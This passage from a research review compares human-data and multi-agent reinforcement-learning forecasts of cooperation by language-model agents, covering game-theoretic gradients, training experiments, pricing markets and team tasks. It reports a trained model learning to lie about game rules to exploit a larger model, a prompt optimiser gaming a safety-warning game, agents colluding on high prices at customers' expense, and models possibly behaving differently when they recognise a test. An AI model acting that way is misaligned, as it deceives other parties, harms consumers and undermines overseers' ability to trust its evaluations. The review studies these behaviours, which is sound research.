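This is −0.25 when p is 0.5, −0.09 when p is 0.9 and about −0.01 when p is 0.99. It is always negative, so starting with high cooperation slows the move to defection but doesn't reverse it. If training follows this gradient in small steps, a model that starts at 99% cooperation takes about eight times as long to fall to 50% as one that starts at 90%. Sampling can delay the fall further, because a model that cooperates 99% of the time produces no defections in about half of all batches of 64 moves, and those batches provide no evidence that defecting earns a higher reward.

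Repeating the game can change the sign of the gradient. Suppose another round follows with probability δ, the model cooperates with the same probability p in every round, and cooperating now raises the probability that its partner cooperates in the next round by s. The partner's cooperation is worth 2 points to the model, so the gradient for a round becomes p(1 − p)(2δs − 1). Training against tit-for-tat, for which s is 1, increases cooperation if δ is above one half. If the partner ignores the model's moves, training still leads to defection because s is 0.

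Other training targets produce different behavior. If the reward is the two players' combined score, cooperating raises it by 1 point, so training favors cooperation. If the target is to imitate people who cooperate with probability h, the gradient is h − p, where p is the model's probability of cooperating, and it reaches zero when the model cooperates as often as people do.

| Training target | Gradient on the logit | Where training leads |
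|---|---|---|
| Own payoff, one round | −p(1 − p) | Defection |
| Own payoff, repeated game | p(1 − p)(2δs − 1) | Cooperation only if the partner reciprocates enough |
| Total payoff, one round | p(1 − p) | Cooperation |
| Human choices | h − p | The human rate |

Imitation can also change a model much faster than reward. If people cooperate 35% of the time and the model cooperates 99% of the time, the imitation gradient is −0.64, about 65 times the size of the reward gradient.

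### Training each agent on its own payoffs

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three two-player games of ten rounds each. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. The prompt labeled the actions A and B and did not name the game.

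In Split No-Comm, each player requests some of the available hats, books and balls. An item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players can see all the values. If the players together request more of an item than is available, they share it in proportion to their requests.

In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages before making their requests. If both ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5 per player. If they are honest and leave all the coins to the player who values them more, the average is 50. Since each player has the winning hand about half the time, both score higher over many rounds if they do this.

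The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which played copies of themselves. Their method was a multi-agent version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several complete games that share the same random events. If G is the discounted total that an agent earns from a given round onward, the advantage of its move in that round is

A = G in this game − the average G in the other games of the group

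Training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and moves with a negative advantage less likely. Each agent's G includes only its own payoffs, so the agents were independent learners, except that they started from language models already trained on human text.

In all three games, every model ended up earning what greedy players earn. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models started above that level and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy players before falling back, while Llama and Gemma started with low earnings and went straight to greedy play. Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained on games of random length, so a fixed last round doesn't explain the result.

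In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins. The two behaviors are compatible, because a lie can't change the split if both players will request everything.

Lying did emerge against a partner that could be misled. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model kept fixed and run with low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to gain at its partner's expense. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and asked for less. In its written reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B worked through the arithmetic but didn't consider whether Qwen might be deceiving it. GPT-5 nano could also be exploited, although the researchers trained against it only once.

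These experiments support MARL over human data as a predictor more clearly than any of the prompting experiments do. The trained models' cooperation disappeared, whereas human contributions decline over time but seldom disappear. Equilibrium theory also predicts greedy play, and MARL's prediction differs only in that agents reach it gradually.

### Teaching agents to reciprocate

Changing the learning rule changed the outcome, as LOLA had done for small networks. LOLA is impractical for language models because its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues used a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. Where GRPO uses agent 1's own advantage in round t, A₁(t), Advantage Alignment uses

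A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

where the sum runs over the earlier rounds k, A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, γ discounts rounds that are further apart, and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum measures how well agent 1 has done recently. If it has done well, the added term favours moves that help the partner, and if it has done badly, the term favours moves that hurt the partner.

Training moves the learner toward rewarding good treatment and punishing bad treatment. Suppose that in the second round, cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the learner and +2 for its partner. If the learner's advantage in the first round was +3, cooperation has a value of −1 + 2.43 = 1.43 under the settings used for the prisoner's dilemma (β = 0.5, γ = 0.9), so training makes it more likely. If the first-round advantage was −3, the value is −1 − 2.43 = −3.43, so training makes cooperation less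 likely.

In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of agents trained this way earned an average of 2.96 points per round out of a possible 3, compared with 1.0 without the added term. The table shows average payoffs per round in the other games. Where a pair has two figures, the first is for the player named first.

| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 | 27.5 |
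| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

The agents cooperated with one another and lost little to greedy partners. They also took advantage of partners that always cooperated, which conditional cooperators would have no reason to do. This suggests that the agents reciprocated to raise their own earnings, as LOLA agents do.

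When the researchers froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new model against it with ordinary GRPO, the new model learned to cooperate. Sandholm and Crites had earlier found that Q-learners also learned to cooperate against tit-for-tat. In the worked example's terms, the frozen agent's reciprocity made s large enough to reverse the gradient.

The method is not yet dependable. In each of the two splitting games, two of eight training runs ended with greedy payoffs. When training left out practice against older versions of the agent, the payoff in Split No-Comm fell to the greedy level. With the same settings, all three runs on an Olmo model broke down into malformed text. A forecaster would need to know these training details as well as the payoffs. Advantage Alignment also needs access to the partner's advantages during training, which companies with competing agents are unlikely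 to share.

### Rewarding totals and rules

Rewarding agents for their combined points is simpler and, as expected from the gradient, produces cooperation. Piche and colleagues trained agents this way in Trust-and-Split, and pairs of them earned 49.9 points each out of a possible 50. Against greedy agents they earned only 17.5, less than if they had been greedy themselves.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b, a very small model, on several different rewards in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its opponent was either tit-for-tat or another model that was also learning. One reward was the model's own payoff. A second, which they call utilitarian, was the two players' combined payoff. A third, which they call deontological, penalized defecting against a player who had cooperated in the previous round. A fourth combined this penalty with the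 model's own payoff.

The combined reward shows how a rule can lead a self-interested agent to reciprocate. With this experiment's payoffs, defecting gains 1 point in any single round, so if the penalty is larger than 1, the best move within a round is the one tit-for-tat would make.

The models learned strategies that fitted their moral rewards, and some of those strategies carried over to other simple games. The training prompt asked for the highest possible score in points and didn't mention the moral goals. Tennant and colleagues also rewarded some models for their own payoffs first, then switched to a moral reward halfway through training. The second stage could undo the selfish strategy learned in the first, which is direct evidence that the last reward can matter more than earlier ones. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the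 models had learned anything general.

Developers can train models on examples instead of rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated what a purely self-interested player and a morally motivated player would choose in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then used these choices to fine-tune GPT-4o. If such training works, a forecaster most needs to know which of the two players the developer chose to copy.

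A higher score doesn't prove that agents are cooperating, though. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) used a game in which an agent can pay to discover which of its partner's options is unsafe and then post a warning. A procedure that repeatedly rewrote the prompt to improve the score raised Muse Spark 1.1's team success rate from 22% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which agents paid for the information fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new prompt exploited the fact that the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant removed the link between value and danger, success fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one, it fell to zero.

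Reward also affects what agents learn to do to one another. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained agents on complete hidden-role games such as Avalon and had them play against models without this training. The trained agents became particularly good at working out others' roles and predicting their decisions. In separate voting tasks, they learned to sway other players when the reward measured that influence directly.

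### Training on human choices

Centaur is the best-known attempt to train a language model on human choices rather than game rewards. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. They wrote out each session as text and trained the model to predict only the parts that recorded a person's response. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only added ones, which amounted to 0.15% of the total.

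Centaur's test score is the average negative log-likelihood of people's actual choices under the model. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%. The next table converts all the scores to probabilities. The specialised models are existing psychological models of particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
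| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice among three options, after training that included two-option versions | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | – |

Most of Psych-101 concerns individual learning and decisions, and Binz and colleagues still plan to add economic games. They tested Centaur on the human choices from the repeated games that Akata and colleagues ran with GPT-4, which were not in the training data, and report that it captured them well. In another test, which used four economic games, Centaur predicted moves correctly 64% of the time when the player was a person but only 35% when the player was an artificial agent. People showed the same difference. A model trained to predict people can evidently be poor at predicting artificial agents.

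Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like a person. For example, someone choosing between two slot machines might switch after the better machine changes. A rule that predicts that they will repeat their last choice will be right in almost every round, but it may never switch when it has to play by itself.

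One test of Centaur used a task with two machines, one of which paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds reversed after 50 rounds. The test data came from a standard learning model rather than from people, and Centaur predicted the choices in it better than Llama did. But when Centaur played by itself, it never switched machines in some runs, and Llama's own play looked more like the expected reversal. In a card-sorting task outside its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people do.

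The two teams also disagree about a task that tests whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't adjust to the number of choices left the way people do. The earnings result could still hold, since a player can match people's average earnings without adjusting as they do. In repeated dilemmas, human data might therefore be better for predicting a Centaur-like agent's average level of cooperation than for predicting how its cooperation changes over time.

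Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur follows its instructions. They chose the four tasks on which it did best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order always to press the key J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. When given only the sequence of key presses, it still did so on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the sequences, such as how often people repeat a choice. However, it predicted best with the original instructions.

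Ignoring an absurd instruction would be a serious failing in a language agent, whose play should depend on the rules of the game, but it is a minor one in a model trained to predict people who never received that instruction.

Other criticism concerns Centaur as a model of the mind. Critics in a Science report (2025) pointed out that it recalls more digits and reacts faster than people can. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. These objections matter less to a forecaster, who needs only the behaviour to match. In Centaur's favour, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories AI agents developed from its simulated participants can also hold for people, based on human choices from ten separate experiments.

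For cooperation, the available evidence is thin, and in the 11–20 game even the Nash equilibrium was slightly closer to people than Centaur was.

### How training affects the choice of forecast

Whether human experiments or multi-agent reinforcement learning predicts cooperation better may depend on what the last stage of training rewarded. If each agent was trained on its own payoffs, independent learners predict its behaviour better, unless its partner reciprocates. If the agents were trained on human choices, human data should predict their average behaviour better, though Centaur's independent play shows that this can fail over many rounds. If training rewarded the group's total or compliance with a rule, the forecast should start from that reward, because neither human averages nor independent learners help much.

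*Coopshift*'s comparison of training stages complicates this claim. Liu and colleagues had copies of each model play social dilemmas for 200 rounds and told them each time that there was a 99% chance of another round. In six games with two possible actions, showing agents the last 40 rounds instead of only the last two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in models with only pretraining, 8 points in models also trained on written examples, and 11 points in models trained further on preferences or reward.

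Most of the change therefore came from training on examples, before the final stage of training on reward. The response to incentives followed the same pattern. In the public goods game with 40 visible rounds, pretrained models contributed 57–60% of the time at every return per token, while fully trained models contributed 42% of the time when the return was 0.8 and 31% when it was 0.4. The prompts set a long-run payoff as the objective, so both later stages may have made the models better at reading and following the prompt, which a forecaster who looked only at the final reward would miss.

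Commercial models also differ from one another more than this division suggests. In a version of Malenfant's game with scripted partners, an agent that pays for the warning loses 0.35 points plus a fee and gains its share of the team's reward. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was just below the level that made paying profitable, and always paid when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46% of all the decisions where paying lowered its own score, and Fable 5 in 98%, although both could identify which choice earned more. An independent learner trained on these payoffs would end up playing like GPT-5.6 Sol, not like Fable 5.

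The training in these experiments differs greatly from what commercial models receive. Piche and colleagues trained small models on one game at a time, and an agent could increase its reward by taking from its partner. Commercial models earn rewards from raters and for correct answers, without taking anything from other agents, so their training doesn't directly create the incentive to defect in the worked example. According to Piche and colleagues, developers currently train agents as if other agents were a fixed part of the environment.

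That could change if companies started training agents on what they earn in negotiations or markets. The cost would hardly deter them. Each run of Trust-and-Split took about 48 hours on a single graphics processor, and training a model to exploit GPT-5 nano took a similar amount of computing plus about $300 in access fees.

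## Pricing, team work and deployed agents

Sellers who compete on price face a social dilemma of their own. They cooperate with one another by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense. In most of the earlier games, human data predicted more cooperation than independent learners did, but in pricing it can be the other way round. Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that independent Q-learners sustain prices above the competitive level, with no messages and no instruction to collude. People often manage this when two of them compete, but rarely when there are four, as Huck, Normann and Oechssler reported in 2004. (Their sellers chose quantities rather than prices, so the comparison is rough.)

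### Two sellers

Most of the experiments with language agents copy the market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each unit costs a seller 1 to supply. With two sellers charging p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The final 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium price is 1.47, while a price of 1.92 gives the two sellers the largest joint profit.

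If these were the only two prices, the sellers would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns about 34 if both charge 1.92 and 22 if both charge 1.47. If only one charges 1.47, it earns about 37 and the other earns 12. When the market repeats, both high and low prices can be equilibria, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If any price cut leads both sellers to charge 1.47 from then on, neither gains by cutting if its weight on the next round's profit, relative to this round's, is at least (37 − 34)/(37 − 22), or about 0.2.

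In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself. It didn't know the demand formula or that its competitor was a computer. The researchers instructed it to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

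The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. In the first, they repeated that the agent should not undermine its profits. In the second, they encouraged risky experiments and noted that undercutting a competitor usually raises sales. Prices ended up above 1.47 with both versions but were clearly higher with the first, sometimes above 1.92. With the second, they averaged 1.69. The team tested GPT-5.2 with the first prompt in February 2026, and its prices averaged 1.79.

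MARL therefore predicted the high prices, but not the effect of the wording. The second prompt gave the agents no new information about undercutting. Agents with either prompt always answered yes when Fish and colleagues asked them whether a lower price would bring more sales.

When the two sellers used different prompts, the one with the undercutting prompt earned more. Firms that copied their more successful rival would therefore adopt that prompt, even though sellers earn less when both use it than when both use the other. Payoff-biased imitation creates the same problem in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

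In another test, the researchers told the agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit. Theory predicts that this lowers prices, and an experiment with people found the same effect, but GPT-4's average price barely changed (1.685 against 1.689). A more precise instruction had a larger effect on a different model. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model an explicit discount factor, the weight on the next round's profit. Two sellers with a factor of 0.95 charged 1.80 on average, and two with a factor of zero charged 1.47.

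### Whether the sellers punish price cuts

Calvano's Q-learners kept prices high by answering a price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. Fish and colleagues looked for the same pattern with a regression:

price now = constant + γ × own last price + δ × competitor's last price

With the prompt that led to higher prices, γ was 0.48 and δ was 0.10. These estimates imply that if a competitor permanently cuts its price by 10 cents, the agent cuts its own by 1 cent in the next round and about 2 cents eventually. Fish and colleagues call this consistent with reward and punishment, but the punishment is very mild. Under the demand formula, a seller who cuts its price from 1.80 to 1.70 while the other follows only to 1.78 raises its profit from 32.7 to 34.5 per round. The estimates come mostly from ordinary price movements, so the agents might react more strongly to a drastic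 cut.

The agents may have avoided price cuts because they expected worse retaliation than they would have met. Fish and colleagues tested this by rewinding completed runs and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount. So worry about price wars contributed to high prices, but each effect was only about 5% of the markup that maximises joint profit.

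Other models set high prices less consistently. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the two-prompt experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices exceeded the Nash level in 76% of runs with the first prompt but only 29% with the second, and the average price with the second prompt was below the Nash level. A forecaster who expected any pair of language agents to collude would often have been wrong here.

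### More than two sellers

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of sellers, which makes their study the best test of the human forecast. They ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and stopped a run once all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds. They compared every price with 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. The Nash price falls as sellers join, so the next table uses the demand formula to calculate benchmarks for each market.

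| Sellers | Average price | Nash price | Price with the largest joint profit | Share of the gap covered | Rounds until the run stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 73% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% | Prices never settled |

For five sellers, the price is the lowest one in the last round, so the average must have been at least that high.

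Human data would have predicted less collusion with each additional seller. Collusion did fall from three sellers to five, but it rose from two to three, as the agents went from partial collusion to the best possible price for the group. With four sellers, people rarely collude, yet the agents covered 42% of the gap. Keppo and colleagues conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion, which seems too strong because even the lowest of five prices was about 15% above that market's Nash price. They also report that Calvano's results for Q-learners still held when the number of firms changed. MARL therefore looks like the better guide to markets with four sellers, though the evidence comes from one fairly small model.

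Language agents and Q-learners may not collude in the same way, even when they reach similar prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language agent with a Q-learner, prices never settled within 1,000 rounds. The lower of the two final prices averaged 1.51 if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 if it was still learning, compared with 1.80 for two language agents. Differences between language models mattered less. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one reached 1.78, with the smaller model following the larger one.

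Prices depend on the kind of seller added as well as the number of sellers. In Garra's market, adding a seller that acted at random pushed prices below the corresponding Nash level, whereas adding a third language agent raised prices in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that in markets where buyers and sellers both make offers, language agents acting as sellers colluded more when they could message each other. The high prices they coordinated on often reduced their earnings.

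### Whether games predict team work

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested whether a model's play in games predicts how well copies of it work together. They had 41 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, play six games in two groups, usually of five players each:

- In the weakest-link game, everyone chooses an effort, and the lowest effort determines the benefit to all.
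- In the common-pool game, players take tokens from a shared fund, and whatever remains triples and is divided among them. A second version lets them punish members of their own group.
- In the collective-risk game, players risk losing their savings if the total contribution is too low.
- In the public goods game, players divide tokens between themselves, their group and everyone.
- In the O-Ring game, a team's output is the product of its members' efforts, so one careless member can ruin it.

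Copies of each model then formed four small teams, which prepared a dataset, modelled it, evaluated the results and wrote a report. The tasks included finding faulty sensor readings and detecting a sudden change in animal populations. The four teams shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10 for model use. GPT-5.4-mini scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness, and Kumar and colleagues analysed the scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

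Their regression has the form

score = constant + Σ β × (the model's behaviour in each game) + controls

The controls include three tests of general ability (following instructions, general knowledge and mathematics), the model's size and whether it was a reasoning variant. Each β is the change in score when a model's behaviour in that game is one standard deviation higher and everything else stays the same.

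| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, weakest-link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contribution, collective risk | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Withdrawal, O-Ring | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Extraction, common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Extraction, common pool with punishment | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Giving to the group, public goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

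The 95% intervals exclude zero for all of these effects except the one between common-pool extraction and completeness. So game behaviour gives information about team performance that the ability tests don't, but more cooperative play doesn't reliably go with better work. Models that gave more in the public goods game produced less accurate and less complete reports.

The O-Ring game is the only one whose effect is negative for all three outcomes and remained clearly negative when the researchers measured game behaviour separately from the reports. Even in this game, it's hard to say which behaviour is cooperative. Workers withdraw up to 10 units each from a shared pool and use them to do their jobs. If all ten withdraw 6, each team produces about 54, just above the required 50. If all withdraw 5, each team produces 23 and everyone fails. Withdrawing more than 6 wastes shared resources, but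 withdrawing less can make the team fail, so a low withdrawal could reflect either thrift or a failure to contribute.

Some of the other effects are hard to interpret separately. The two common-pool games measure nearly the same behaviour, and their effects on quality are large and opposite, which often happens when a regression can't separate the effects of two similar predictors. If a model extracts one standard deviation more in both games, its predicted quality rises by only 0.13. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because the analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and condition, but game behaviour differs only between the 41 models, and the prediction equation has no term for other lasting differences between them.

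The science task was also a weak social dilemma. Its instructions gave agents a common project and no separate payoff, so no agent could gain by using up the others' budget. The size of the budget had no detectable effect on any score, which suggests that agents seldom had to compete for it. A self-interested learner rewarded for the finished report would have had good reason to cooperate.

Kumar and colleagues' results therefore support using games to test models. They don't show that human averages predict what models do in those games, and one comparison suggests that the averages don't. In the weakest-link game, human groups usually settle at an average effort of 3 to 4 out of 10. Several small models chose 9.9 or 10, and some larger ones chose between 6.1 and 9.5. The small models also took nearly the maximum from the common pool and contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round in the collective-risk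 game, where a fair share was 1.25. These models seem to have picked large numbers whether or not doing so helped the group.

A change that makes models more cooperative in games may not help with work. Prompting models to consider what others were thinking moved their play toward the best outcome for the group. In the science task, the same kind of prompt slightly improved completeness but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality.

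### The objection to testing cooperation with games

Some researchers in cooperative AI doubt that more experiments with the prisoner's dilemma will help predict how advanced agents behave. They argue that the games are too simple to represent real situations, while complicated simulations make it hard to tell cooperation from general reasoning ability. Language agents also respond to contextual details unrelated to the incentives, and their training data contain the classic games.

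Agents may also cooperate because they are poor strategists. If an agent can't work out how to exploit its partner, its cooperation is weak evidence of what a more capable version would do. This objection applies less to recent experiments than to those of 2023 and 2024, because newer models often find the selfish action and take it when told to maximise their points. But it still applies to some agents, such as the small models in Kumar's games.

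Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. People in laboratory experiments know they are being observed too, so human averages already include some effect of being watched. There is no reason to expect this effect to have the same size, or even the same direction, in language models. A forecast based on either human experiments or multi-agent reinforcement learning might therefore match how models behave in tests but not in deployment.

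The proposed alternative is to measure separate properties of agents, such as altruism, spite, patience, willingness to keep commitments and vulnerability to exploitation. Researchers would first establish how a property affects what happens when agents interact, then measure how strongly a particular agent has it. They would use several tasks for each property, so that one odd wording or familiar game couldn't determine the result. They would then use simulations to check predictions made from these measurements.

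The pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues come close to the first step. Changing one seller's patience while holding the rest of the market fixed lowered the average price from 1.80 to 1.62. Denying one seller access to its rival's past prices lowered it to 1.58. The approach could still fail if researchers leave out an important property, or if an agent's properties change depending on which other agents it interacts with.

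A forecaster who measured an agent's properties would not need to decide whether it is more like a person or a Q-learner. The forecaster could then use human experiments to learn how conditional cooperation affects a group, and MARL to learn what happens when agents are patient or envious, as in the gridworlds that Hughes and colleagues used.

### Evidence from deployed agents

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but Keppo and colleagues note that such uses are too recent to have produced large-scale public data. They cite Assad and colleagues (2024), who studied older pricing software and found that margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted it. That result is consistent with collusion between algorithms, but it isn't evidence about language agents.

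The best-known case of a damaged commons involves web crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically. Operators of small code-hosting sites have complained that crawlers gathering data for AI companies overloaded their servers. The companies got the data, and the sites paid for the traffic. People often overuse a shared resource under these conditions, as did the learners that Perolat and colleagues trained and language agents in simulated commons. Crawlers generally follow rules that people wrote, though, so their behaviour may be better evidence about the companies than about any language model.

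METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents had collaborated during tests without being asked to. People do this when they have a common purpose, and reinforcement learners can learn to do it when helping one another raises their own rewards. To tell which of the two better predicts how language agents behave, researchers would need a case in which an agent could have done better for itself by not helping.
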